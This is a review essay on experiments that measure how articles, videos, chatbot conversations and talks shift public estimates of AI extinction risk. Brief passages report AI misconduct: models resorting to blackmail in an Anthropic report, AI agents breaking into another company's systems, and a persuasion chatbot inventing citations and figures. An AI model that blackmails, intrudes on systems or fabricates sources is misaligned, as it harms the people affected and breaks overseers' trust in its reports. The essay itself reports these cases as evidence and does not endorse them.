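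People who answered by pressing a button gave much lower estimates before reading anything than people who typed a number. Two of the buttons were for "under 1%" and "1–5%", and Young suggested that seeing them made a low answer feel more acceptable. Button users changed their answers about as often as people who typed, even though buttons can hide small changes (someone who goes from 8% to 20% presses the same button twice). This result surprised Grace.

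To calculate averages, AI Impacts converted each button to a single number, using something like the geometric mean of its range. For the 5–25% button, that is the square root of 5 × 25, or about 11%, which is also the median for the whole poll. The match may be a coincidence, but the median could partly reflect how AI Impacts converted one popular button.

### The argument about music

One of the eleven texts in the main poll was a decoy. It opened like the others, with the promise of an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but the argument was only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. That is no reason to expect extinction, so the text should not have changed readers' beliefs about the risk.

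The decoy ranked third from last at raising people's estimates, ahead of two of the ten real arguments, but third from the top for being "compelling". Grace took this as evidence against the idea that people can tell arguments from random noise. A reader of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* suggested that the decoy rated as compelling because it was a perfectly good argument that AI will contribute to music, and the survey hadn't specified what the argument should be compelling for.

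That explanation doesn't cover the probability estimates, where the main problem is small samples. Five hundred people were divided among eleven texts, or about 45 per text. At the overall rates, nine people raised their estimate and seven lowered it after reading a typical argument, so two or three inattentive participants could move an argument several places in the ranking. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero, which would lower the average of a group of 45 by more than half a percentage point.

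The arguments that raised estimates most were about human affairs getting out of hand: people using AI to build catastrophic weapons or other tools, events moving too fast for anyone to control, and people with conflicting values gaining far more power to act on them. Arguments about AI systems as a rival species, or as capable agents with their own goals, came next. The arguments that Grace and Young had thought weakest did roughly worst. This pattern is some reassurance that the answers were not pure noise, and it fits the common intuition that human misuse is easier to picture than a machine with its own aims. But 45 people per argument is too small a sample to justify choosing a campaign message based on the ranking.

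### When the message includes the other side

In the first poll, many participants called an argument fairly compelling and then lowered their estimates, which baffled Grace and Young. The likely cause was a list of counterarguments that AI Impacts had printed under each argument. With this list included, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. Estimates rose overall when participants saw the arguments without the counterarguments.

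This comparison involves only 40 people, but it is harder to dismiss than the main poll. If the 28 who moved had been equally likely to move in either direction, a split at least this lopsided, 21 to 7, would occur only about once in 80 tries. The weakness is that AI Impacts changed the text between polls instead of randomly assigning people within one poll to see the counterarguments or not.

One reader of the post found it embarrassing that adding counterarguments could reverse the effect, and proposed following each with a reply. The reversal might be less embarrassing than it looks, because someone who starts at 24% has presumably already heard the alarming case, if only in films, and may be hearing the case against it for the first time. Counterarguments also don't always lower people's estimates. The audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed heard objections during a much longer event,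 with Soares there to answer them, and its average estimate rose.

### Why citing experts backfired

The argument from expert opinion did worst of all the texts in the main poll, below even the one about music. Grace found this striking because people constantly cite expert opinion in public to justify concern about extinction.

The argument's wording probably explains the drop. It told people that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction, and several readers of the post pointed out that 5% was lower than many participants' own estimates. If you think the risk is 24% and learn that experts say 5%, it is sensible to lower your estimate. Researchers in the field consider 5% shockingly high for the death of everyone, but a member of the public who had loosely said "about a quarter" would find it reassuring.

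Hoes and Gilardi mention what they call a frequently cited survey, in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% probability of outcomes such as human extinction. The median estimate in Rethink Priorities' survey of Americans was three times as high. A campaigner who quotes 5% to a similar audience would reassure most of them, because their own estimates are higher.

Anyone could test this explanation with the data AI Impacts published. If it is right, people who began below 5% should have raised their estimates after reading the expert argument, and people who began well above 5% should have lowered theirs. Button users started lower, so their estimates should have fallen less than the others'. About 45 people read the argument, so even a clear pattern would need repeating with a larger group. One reader suggested testing named individuals instead, such as Geoffrey Hinton and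 Yoshua Bengio, whose views are further from 5%, with the sceptical AI researcher Yann LeCun as a comparison.

There is also evidence that people do not reject expert opinion about AI outright. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which messages about scientific consensus increased support for AI. Experts can surely persuade people to support beneficial uses of AI more easily than they can persuade them that AI may kill everyone. Still, the result makes the low number a more likely cause of the failure than the appeal to experts.

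### Articles and stories

Full articles have moved people further than headlines, though usually on other questions. In May 2024, American researchers surveyed 3,165 people. Some read a mock news article of about 400 words on the harms AI might do to jobs, health care, public safety, education and everyday life. Others read a matching article on the benefits, and a control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI. On a seven-point scale, the article on harms made people's expectations of AI's effects 0.80 points more negative, and the article on benefits made them 0.40 points more positive. The article on harms also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points.

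The effect of 0.80 is larger than those Hoes and Gilardi found, but these answers were easier to shift. The article said, for instance, that students might stop learning to write, and the survey then asked whether AI would be good or bad for education, so people could answer by repeating what they had just read. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, which they could not do in the control group. The groups that read articles ended up more than a third smaller than the control group. If the groups started out the same size, the researchers were comparing fairly patient readers with everybody, and patient readers may have had different views of AI to begin with.

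An experiment published in 2021 suggests that a passing mention of extinction has little effect. Some participants read one sentence warning that AI brings many dangers and could end humanity. Of those who read a negative message, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who read no message. Many participants had probably never used a chatbot, and the single sentence gave no reason to believe its warning.

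An experiment by a master's student at the University of Oxford dealt more directly with extinction. The student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles about how AI could cause a global catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article was frightening throughout, one focused on promising efforts to reduce the danger, and one moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated existential risk "extremely high", the top of a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Its readers were also a third as likely as the control group to choose "extremely low".

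Those differences are substantial, although 9% of a group of about 300 is only about 27 people. They also show that a small rise in the average can come from a few readers who become very alarmed while most hardly react. Readers found the frightening article less credible than the others, which reduced its effect. Because the student wrote only one article for each tone, another difference between the texts could explain part of the result.

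Concrete detail may also matter. A reader of Grace's post noticed that the AI Impacts arguments contained no real examples and thought this could make them seem incomplete. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, Ward and colleagues gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a short story about a danger from AI, such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition or the design of chemical weapons. Each story either described a single victim or gave statistics about the scale of the problem. Concern rose after every story, but it rose more after those about a victim, which people also found more vivid.

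The rise after every story is weak evidence because Ward and colleagues asked the same people before and after. The difference between the versions is stronger evidence because readers of both answered the same questions twice. Extinction is awkward to cover this way because it has no victims yet to interview. But the study's most compelling story was fictional, about someone harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed, so a victim need not be real to hold a reader's attention.

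### How much of the effect is noise?

The estimate of 1.3 points from AI Impacts is the most direct answer to how far a short argument moves someone's probability of extinction or disempowerment. A rough calculation shows how far to trust it. Suppose that the 35% of people who changed their answers typically moved by 20 points, some up and some down. The changes across the whole sample would then have a standard deviation of about 12 points:

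√(0.35 × 20²) ≈ 11.8

About 455 people read real arguments, so the margin of error on their average change would be about 1.1 points. The true rise could be from almost nothing to about 2.4 points.

Even that gives the arguments too much credit, because they should be compared with the decoy argument about music. Only about 45 people read the decoy, so the margin of error on the difference would be around 3.6 points. A real argument could have been three points more persuasive than the decoy, which the poll might easily have missed, or no more persuasive at all.

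Hoes and Gilardi's samples were large enough to rule out chance for their main result, so short messages do have some immediate effect. A reasonable guess is that a single short argument raises the average estimate by one or two points. These experiments don't support the claim that a paragraph of text will raise it by ten.

The guess is also based on answers people gave in 2024, when concern about AI ending the human race was close to its lowest in YouGov's polling. They had not yet read about AI agents breaking into another company's systems. The same argument might persuade more people now that there is an example in the news, or fewer if those open to it have already changed their minds.

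Settling the matter would take a larger but feasible experiment. If answers vary as much as in the calculation above, researchers would need about 2,200 people reading a real argument and another 2,200 reading an irrelevant one to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference. FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* describes a sample of 8,255 American adults, nearly twice the number needed, for research on how to talk about AI's social effects.

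## Does it matter whether the case is read, watched or discussed?

The headlines, arguments and stories described so far all reached people as text. Many people first encounter the idea that AI could kill everyone in another form, such as a news clip, a film or an argument with a friend. Little research compares these forms for extinction risk itself, so most of the good evidence comes from experiments on ordinary political issues.

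### News articles and news videos

In December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory surveyed 500 Americans and Dutch people in ten groups of 50. Each group answered the same questions before and after reading a news article or watching a video about AI extinction risk. On average, people put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century at 13.5% beforehand and 20.3% afterwards. Videos raised the estimates by 4.8 percentage points more than articles did.

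The rise of 6.8 points is about five times what AI Impacts got from its short written arguments. Demand effects may have inflated it, because there was no comparison group and the subject of the article or video was obvious. But AI Impacts also asked people the same question before and after a message, so its participants faced much the same pressure, and I suspect some of the gap is real. An article or video has room for examples and named experts, and the idea was probably newer to people a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT than in 2024. The Observatory did not measure how long the rise lasted.

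The Observatory got a less favorable result when it asked people to name the three most likely causes of extinction before and after they read or watched an item. On average, 40% added AI or moved it up their list, with a range from 26% to 64% depending on the item. Fewer than 10% had named AI at the start, so at least half of the participants must have left it out of their top three just after reading or watching something about it. Some of those who added AI may only have been reminded of the risk, rather than persuaded of it.

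The advantage for video is hard to interpret because the videos and articles had different content. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* lists a video of Elon Musk and a CNN segment on Stephen Hawking's warning, while the articles came from Vox, Salon and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. When readers of the study discussed why the CNN segment had done so well, one credited Hawking's reputation, which would have counted in print too, and another credited the smooth delivery of James Barrat, who speaks in the segment.

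The Observatory ran a second study in April 2023, with 350 Americans and again 50 people per item. The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* gives these average changes:

| Item | Chance of extinction from AI | Concern (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| *Time*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | +11 points | +1.3 |
| CNBC | +9 | +1.3 |
| CNN | +9 | +1.5 |
| *The Economist* | about +8 | +1.5 |
| Fox News video | about +8 | +0.7 |
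| Fox News article | about +4 | +0.9 |
| *Time*, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | about +4 | +1.3 |

Fox News supplied both an article and a video, so comparing them at least keeps the outlet the same. The video raised estimates about twice as much, but the article raised concern slightly more. If the changes in people's answers had a standard deviation of 12 points, as in the calculation for AI Impacts, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of 50 would be nearly five points, so the four-point gap between the Fox items could easily be chance. The two *Time* articles differed more, by seven points, which suggests that the choice of article can matter at least as much as the choice between print and video.

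### The same words on screen and on paper

To isolate the effect of the medium, researchers have to keep the words the same. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues did this in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (2021), with 7,609 Americans and 72 short clips. Two thirds were political advertisements, and the rest were popular YouTube clips about COVID-19. For each clip, they randomly assigned people to watch it, read a transcript that also described the pictures, or see nothing.

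One clip showed Senator Bernie Sanders calling for free public college. The researchers then asked whether people believed that Sanders had really said this and, separately, whether they agreed that public college should be free, which people could reject even if they were certain he had said it.

The table gives the effects in standard deviations. If people's answers on a 0–100 scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 0.08 would be two points.

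| Outcome | Comparison | Political ads | COVID-19 clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believing the event happened | Video against transcript | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreeing with the claim | Video against transcript | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Agreeing with the claim | Transcript against nothing | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Willingness to share | Video against transcript | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Video made people noticeably more confident that an event had happened, but only slightly more likely to agree with the message. Across all the clips, the largest effect on agreement was smaller than the smallest effect on belief that the event had happened.

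The word "minimal" in the title slightly understates video's advantage. Reading transcripts of the political ads raised agreement by 0.07 compared with no message, and video added another 0.08, so watching had about twice the effect of reading. Both effects were small, though, and transcripts are dull to read. Wittenberg and colleagues point out that an article or opinion piece might do better, which would narrow the gap.

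This suggests that a video of Geoffrey Hinton warning about extinction would leave people surer that he gave the warning than a written version would. That helps a little, since his warning is evidence only to people who believe it is genuine. But a video can't show an extinction that hasn't happened, so viewers still have to accept an argument about the future, and video is only slightly better than text at getting people to accept arguments. I expect video to help more with people who doubt that AI systems have already done alarming things, because that dispute is about whether an event took place.

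### What a conversation adds

In conversation, people can raise objections and get answers, whereas a writer has to guess what readers will object to. In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how much difference conversation makes in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. A chatbot tried to persuade people of a set position on a political issue. Some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message by the same AI model, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after.

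Conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o raised agreement by 2.9 points more than its written message did, an advantage of 41%. For GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, the advantage was 3.6 points, or 52%. Those figures imply that the written messages moved people by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10. But the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, while most people can read a 200-word message in about one minute, so some of the advantage may come from the extra material rather than the conversational format.

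The chatbots' success depended heavily on factual claims. The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies that campaigners regard highly, moral reframing (tying an argument to the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (listening and sharing experiences), did worse than that basic instruction. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Giving the models information about the person they were talking to added less than half a point.

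*Just the Facts* (2026) supports the same explanation with experiments on a different kind of belief, in which chatbots argued people out of conspiracy theories. The effect was clearly weaker when the chatbot was forbidden to use evidence or reasoned counterargument, but not detectably weaker when people were told in advance that the chatbot would try to persuade them.

Conversation without much information seems to persuade less. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), ordinary people paid to argue with strangers by text moved them by 4.7 points. That is less than the roughly 7 points from reading 200 words in the 2025 experiments, although the issues were different. In the 2026 study, elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, moved their partners by 8.3 points, and AI moved people by 4.6 points more than the debaters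 did.

The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. But in *Just the Facts*, a chatbot that used half as many words did just as well. Perhaps a chatbot can keep its best evidence when it cuts half its words, but not when it cuts five sixths of them.

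More facts won't necessarily help a campaigner persuade people about AI extinction, because the facts have to support the campaigner's case. The 5% figure that AI Impacts attributed to experts apparently reassured people. The chatbot experiments also measured political opinions instead of probabilities, on topics that included climate change, public sector pay and mortgage rates (LSE, *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds*, 2025).

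We found no randomized test of a chatbot arguing for AI extinction risk. The closest evidence comes from a chatbot that MikhailSamin (2025) invited the public to try in *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*. Users rated how helpful its answers were on a scale that ended at "Completely changed my mind". The 24 ratings had a median of 5 and an average of 4.46. There was no comparison group, and users chose whether to talk to the chatbot and whether to rate it. One person who gave it a zero explained that they had already been convinced.

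### Persuasive but less accurate

A reader who tried that chatbot accused it of making things up. It had cited a paper for a 69% figure that wasn't in it, and a passage that didn't exist. MikhailSamin accepted that the chatbot invented links and some specifics, but replied that conversations were mostly about arguments and seldom about surveys.

The 2025 experiments suggest that this is a common problem with persuasive chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 claims and found that 81% were accurate. They mostly used another AI model for the checking, and its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. But telling the chatbots to concentrate on facts, the strategy that persuaded best, made the strongest models less accurate. Under that instruction, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

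The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it became less accurate and no more persuasive. A model pushed to produce many facts probably runs out of true ones and starts adding false ones. If so, an honest campaigner loses little by having someone check every claim and remove the false ones, and avoids giving critics an easy way to dismiss the whole argument.

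### A nuclear war on television

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film in which nuclear weapons destroy Kansas City and the survivors sicken in the countryside. Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons organised viewing parties because they expected the film to win people over, while conservatives expected panic. Both were wrong, according to *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012), a history of the film's reception. Telephone hotlines for distressed viewers stayed mostly quiet, and in one poll, support for the freeze movement was unchanged.

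For *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the film on the night of the broadcast. Views on weapons and nuclear war had hardly changed. The one surprise was a rise in support for President Reagan, whose arms build-up the freeze campaigners opposed. The administration had worked to present the film as supporting its own position. Straight after the broadcast, Secretary of State George Shultz told viewers that the film showed why nuclear war was unacceptable, a view he said had been the basis of American policy for decades.

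Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, asked different questions and found much more change. They surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. In the second survey, nuclear war was more on people's minds, and they had changed their estimates of how likely it was. They felt less able to do anything about it and thought they were less likely to survive it. Even so, more of them intended to take part in activities against nuclear war, especially if they had seen the film.

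The two studies are compatible, because a film can make people think about a danger, and feel worse about it, without changing which policy they favour. Support for a freeze also had little room to grow, since polls in 1982 had already put it as high as 80%. Overpeck describes two families, one for disarmament and one for deterrence, who agreed that the film opposed deterrence but kept their own views. He also mentions a poll in *Time* in which more people thought nuclear war less likely after watching. One poll is weak evidence, but it suggests that a frightening film doesn't have to raise people's estimates of the danger.

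Schofield and Pavelchak found many of the same changes in people who hadn't watched the film as in those who had. They took this as a sign that the publicity around the film had its own effect, which is plausible after weeks of newspaper and magazine coverage. Other news during a tense month of the Cold War could also explain it, and comparing viewers with non-viewers can't separate the effect of that news from the effect of the publicity.

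### Who chooses to watch

The closest equivalent for AI is *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices* (2026) describes how co-director Daniel Roher, an expectant father, sets out to understand the technology his child will grow up with. In *Movie Review*, thezvi praised the film for giving simplified versions of the right reasons to worry about existential risk. Roher then looks for grounds for optimism and ends up somewhere between hope and dread.

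No known study measures the film's effect on its audience; there are only reviews and reports of screenings. A survey at the cinema door would reach only people who chose to come, a problem that also affects *An Inconvenient Truth*, the 2006 climate documentary. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* judged that the film was for mainstream audiences who only occasionally use a chatbot, but those people may not be the ones who bought tickets.

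How much a message moves the public depends on how many people it reaches as well as on how much it moves each of them:

change in the public's average = share of people reached × average change among them

If an article reaches 1% of adults and raises their estimates by 3 points, it adds 0.03 points to the national average. A video that reaches 5% and raises their estimates by 3.5 points adds 0.175, nearly six times as much, almost entirely because more people saw it. Experiments that make everyone watch or read can't detect this advantage. MIT News quotes Rand, who worked on the comparison of videos with transcripts, as saying that video may simply catch the eye of more people as they scroll.

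In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot and paid them to use it. For some, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation. That conversation shifted views by 0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.034 for the eight weeks of quiet persuasion.

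After five weeks, only a third of the people with the persuasive chatbot had encountered the subject, and 40% never did, even after the researchers began suggesting economic topics to everyone. Low exposure explains only part of the difference, and a passing remark evidently also persuades people less than a real argument does. If the whole effect came from the 60% who did encounter the subject, the effect on them would still be only about 0.06 standard deviations, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

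Extinction would probably come up even less often than basic income, which is at least connected to jobs and money. Campaigners could pay for people's attention. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an estimate that persuasion by chatbot costs $48 to $75 per voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The same research found that traditional methods are currently easier to scale.

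Ordinary news coverage may reach far more people than any campaign. In surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory, the share of Americans who named AI as a likely cause of extinction before being shown any material rose from 6.9% in December 2022 to 12.3% in April 2023. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share had roughly doubled again in a later survey of 300 people. These were small online samples, but almost none of the respondents can have got the idea from the Observatory's own experiments.

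People who know little about AI risk may be the easiest to persuade but also the hardest to reach. At the Harvard talk, Kestin and Soares found that 60% of those who knew little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them. But people who know little and aren't curious are unlikely to buy a ticket for a documentary about AI risk or start a conversation with a chatbot designed to discuss it.

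## Do longer arguments persuade more than shorter ones?

A campaigner with an hour can give examples and answer objections, but fewer people will listen for an hour than for a minute. Psychologists have tested length most directly by varying how many arguments people read on ordinary subjects such as university exams. Studies of AI risk have used material ranging from texts that take under two minutes to read to an event that lasted about an hour, but no known study in this area has varied length alone.

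### Three arguments or nine

People often find a case more convincing when it contains more arguments. The Rotman School of Management describes an experiment in which participants thought a defendant guiltier the more arguments the prosecution made, and less guilty the more the defence made. Each argument may have given people another reason to agree, or the length of the list may have impressed them. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, treated judging a case by its length as a rule of thumb.

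Petty and Cacioppo tried to separate the two explanations in 1984. Undergraduates read three or nine arguments for introducing a compulsory final exam, either all strong or all weak. One strong argument was that the national accrediting board would give the university its highest rating. A weak one was that testing graduate students but not undergraduates was like racial discrimination. As in the 1981 experiment, some students believed the exam might start the next year, and others believed it was ten years away.

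Among students who thought the exam was ten years away, nine arguments were more persuasive than three, even when the arguments were weak. According to *論拠の質と数は区別しよう*, a Japanese summary of the experiment, extra arguments made students who might have to sit the exam more favourable when the arguments were strong and less favourable when they were weak.

The experiment only indirectly supports the advice that campaigners should leave out weak arguments. No participants read three strong arguments followed by six weak ones, which is what someone who keeps adding to a leaflet is likely to produce. There is still good reason to expect the weak arguments to make the leaflet less persuasive, because careful readers assume that writers use their best material, so a poor fourth argument suggests that the writer has run out of good ones.

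The evidence that length impresses inattentive people is shakier. Chaiken (1980) found that people with little at stake followed a likable speaker, and that varying the arguments made no difference to them. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* describes a later experiment in which some students got a real stake by voting on their own exam questions. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* reports that nine arguments of moderate quality did no better overall than three. (Marketers get simpler advice: Ariyh's *The rule of three in persuasion* recommends stopping at three claims.)

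It is also unclear how far experiments about exams apply to extinction. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* (2002) argues that the strong and weak arguments differed in how desirable their promised outcomes were, not in how likely they were. Hardly anyone needs persuading that extinction would be bad, but people disagree about whether it will happen. Nine arguments that convince people an exam is desirable might not work for a claim that extinction is likely.

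### From three minutes to seven pages

Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* tested four short texts on 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and relatives, around the start of 2025. Each person read one text and then said how it had changed their concern about catastrophic risks from AI. The whole survey took three minutes on average. Of the participants, 79% reported more concern. The table scores answers from −1 (less concerned) to 3 (much more concerned).

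| Text | Average time on survey | Average change in concern |
|---|---|---|
| Experts are worried about AI | 1 min 37 s | 1.52 |
| AI takes its goals literally | 3 min 5 s | 1.24 |
| A child must hire an adult to run a company | 3 min 11 s | 1.36 |
| A story about gradually losing control | 4 min 11 s | 1.88 |

The text that took longest to read was the most persuasive, but the quickest to read came second. Only 25 people read each text, and chance could easily explain all the differences.

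The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wilson offered one answer for less concern, one for no change and three for more. Someone answering at random would report more concern 60% of the time and score 1.0 on average, while the actual average was 1.5. People also find it hard to judge how their own minds have changed, and can easily be agreeable about a text they have just read. The text about experts included the 5% figure that seems to have lowered people's estimates in the AI Impacts poll, yet 80% of its readers told Wilson they were more concerned. This may be partly because Wilson's text surrounded the figure with other alarming material, such as the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

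Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used a much longer text in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes how people see it, and found little effect. To check that reading could change people's views in a single session, they also gave one group seven to eight pages of warnings. These were excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on experiments in which AI models resorted to blackmail. Of the 100 people in this group, 97 passed a reading test, and only their answers were analysed.

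Hou and colleagues judged the results with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 means that the data are ten times as likely if views changed as if they didn't. Views of AI's effect on society became more negative, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000, and confidence in safety testing fell, with a factor of 37. The factor for fear of losing control of AI was 0.68, which they counted as inconclusive.

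That last result is the most relevant to extinction risk, but it is hard to interpret because the questions changed between the two surveys. Before reading, people considered statements that are easy to accept, such as that humans may come to rely too much on AI. Afterwards they considered more extreme ones, including that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement would probably have fallen even if no one's views had changed.

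Other groups in the experiment make it possible to correct for this. Hou and colleagues randomly assigned 718 other people, after exclusions, to neutral packets about language models or recommendation systems and asked them the same questions. The table compares the changes on five-point scales, using a weighted average for the neutral groups.

| Outcome | Change after warnings | Change after neutral packets | Difference |
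|---|---|---|---|
| Positive view of AI's effect on society | −0.40 | +0.10 | −0.50 |
| Confidence in safety testing | −0.32 | +0.18 | −0.50 |
| Fear of losing control | −0.14 | −0.55 | +0.41 |

Fear of losing control fell in every group, but least among people who had read the warnings. The size of the warnings' effect depends on the comparison group. Fear fell by about 0.35 among readers of the neutral packets about language models, which would put the effect at 0.21. The margin of error would be roughly 0.18 if answers varied about as much in every group. So the warnings probably left people more afraid of losing control than they would otherwise have been, though perhaps only slightly.

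Readers' overall view of whether AI would replace human workers did not change after the warnings, so the warnings did not simply turn them against everything to do with AI. This also makes it less likely that readers were just giving the gloomy answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Hou and colleagues did not ask for a probability of extinction, so their results cannot be converted into percentage points. The nearest comparison is with the headlines that Hoes and Gilardi tested, which raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The seven pages that Hou and colleagues tested took far longer to read and had a similar-sized effect on fear of losing control. The two questions differ too much for this comparison to show that the extra length added nothing, but these results give no evidence that persuasion increases in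 proportion to reading time.

### An hour at Harvard

The longest message in any of these studies is the hour-long event with Soares at Harvard in March 2026. Kestin and Soares found that the audience's average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. How much people's estimates changed depended on how much they had already heard about the subject.

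| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing before.

It makes sense that newcomers moved most. All the groups started from similar estimates, and someone who has already read the book will hear little in an hour that they haven't considered. The fall among experts is much weaker evidence because it comes from two people, who could have changed their answers for many reasons. Kestin and Soares suggest one possibility, that experts engaged more with the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing.

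The answer format also makes the changes look more precise than they are. People chose among seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares replaced each range with its midpoint. Someone who went from 59% to 61% moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which counted as a rise of 20 points. Someone who went from 41% to 59% counted as no change. In all, 29 people moved up and 6 moved down. If each had moved by 20 points, the average would have risen by about five:

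(29 − 6) × 20 ÷ 89 ≈ 5.2 percentage points

The whole result is thus roughly what one would get if 23 more people had moved up one range than down one. Kestin and Soares also report that the median rose from 50% to 70%. That is a bigger jump than the six-point rise in the average, but it means only that the middle person's answer moved up by one range.

The audience was unusual. People had chosen to spend an evening on Soares's book, and their average estimate was already about 50% before he spoke. Only 16 of the 89 people who answered both surveys had heard little or nothing about the subject. Roughly 180 people attended, 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second. Those who didn't answer both may have been less interested or less impressed, so the 89 who did may not represent the rest of the audience.

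There was no comparison group, so the six points also include the effect of any pressure people felt to agree with Soares. Soares co-wrote the book and Kestin moderated the event, so both had a stake in it. They did publish the unflattering result for experts, but researchers with no part in the event would have been better placed to decide what to ask and which numbers to emphasise.

### How to find out what length does

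Comparing figures from different studies can't isolate the effect of length, even when the units are the same. In the Existential Risk Observatory's 2022 study, a few minutes of news articles or videos raised estimates by 6.8 points, slightly more than an hour-long event with Soares did. But the Observatory's participants started at 13.5%, had mostly never thought of AI as a cause of extinction, came from a different population, and were surveyed three years earlier.

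The size of a six-point rise also depends on the starting point, which is easier to see in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The Observatory's averages correspond to odds rising from 0.16 to 0.25, or by about 63%, and the Harvard averages to odds rising from 1.02 to 1.32, or by about 29%, though converting averages this way is only approximate. By this measure the news items look about twice as persuasive as the talk, although the two look equal in percentage points.

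To isolate length, researchers would have to randomly assign people to short and long versions of the same case, with the same author, medium and answer format. Even then, "longer" could mean more arguments or a fuller explanation of the same ones. Four versions would separate these:

| | Brief explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One argument | About 1 minute | About 10 minutes |
| Six arguments | About 6 minutes | About 60 minutes |

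A fifth group would read something irrelevant. If the six brief arguments persuaded more than the single full one, a campaigner should make several arguments briefly, and if they persuaded less, the campaigner should develop the best one. Researchers would also need to count everyone they assigned to a version, including people who stopped reading. Otherwise the hour-long version would look persuasive just because only patient or sympathetic readers finished it.

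This would not be very expensive. If answers have a standard deviation of 12 points, as in the earlier calculation for AI Impacts, about 250 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. Hou and colleagues paid each participant $16.50 for an expected hour of work. At that rate, paying the group given the longest version would cost about $4,100. Detecting a one-point difference would take nine times as many people and raise that cost to about $37,000, but a campaign deciding between clips and hour-long talks could accept the less precise answer.

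Researchers could measure how much a long message persuades people who hear all of it by paying participants to finish. They could also run a second experiment in which participants are free to leave, and count how many leave early.

### What attention costs

Outside an experiment, length determines both how many people start and how many stay. Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), tried to take account of this by estimating how many minutes of viewing each channel gets per dollar. They weighted the minutes by quality:

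quality-adjusted minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

The audience weight is 1 for a person picked at random from the world's population, and higher for viewers with more influence or more useful skills. Fidelity is how well a minute of the video gets its message across, compared with a minute by Robert Miles, a well-known maker of AI safety videos. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the rater wants viewers to hear.

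Chen and Abramovitch found that good channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, and that videos of 5 to 30 minutes did better than long podcasts or short clips. They estimated that an advertisement on YouTube or during the Super Bowl buys only about 8 minutes per dollar, but this comparison favors the channels because the advertising figure is unadjusted. A channel whose audience has a weight of 12, as Miles's does, needs only 20 unadjusted minutes per dollar to score 240. When Chen and Abramovitch gave the Super Bowl's mostly American audience a weight of 3, its figure rose to 24.

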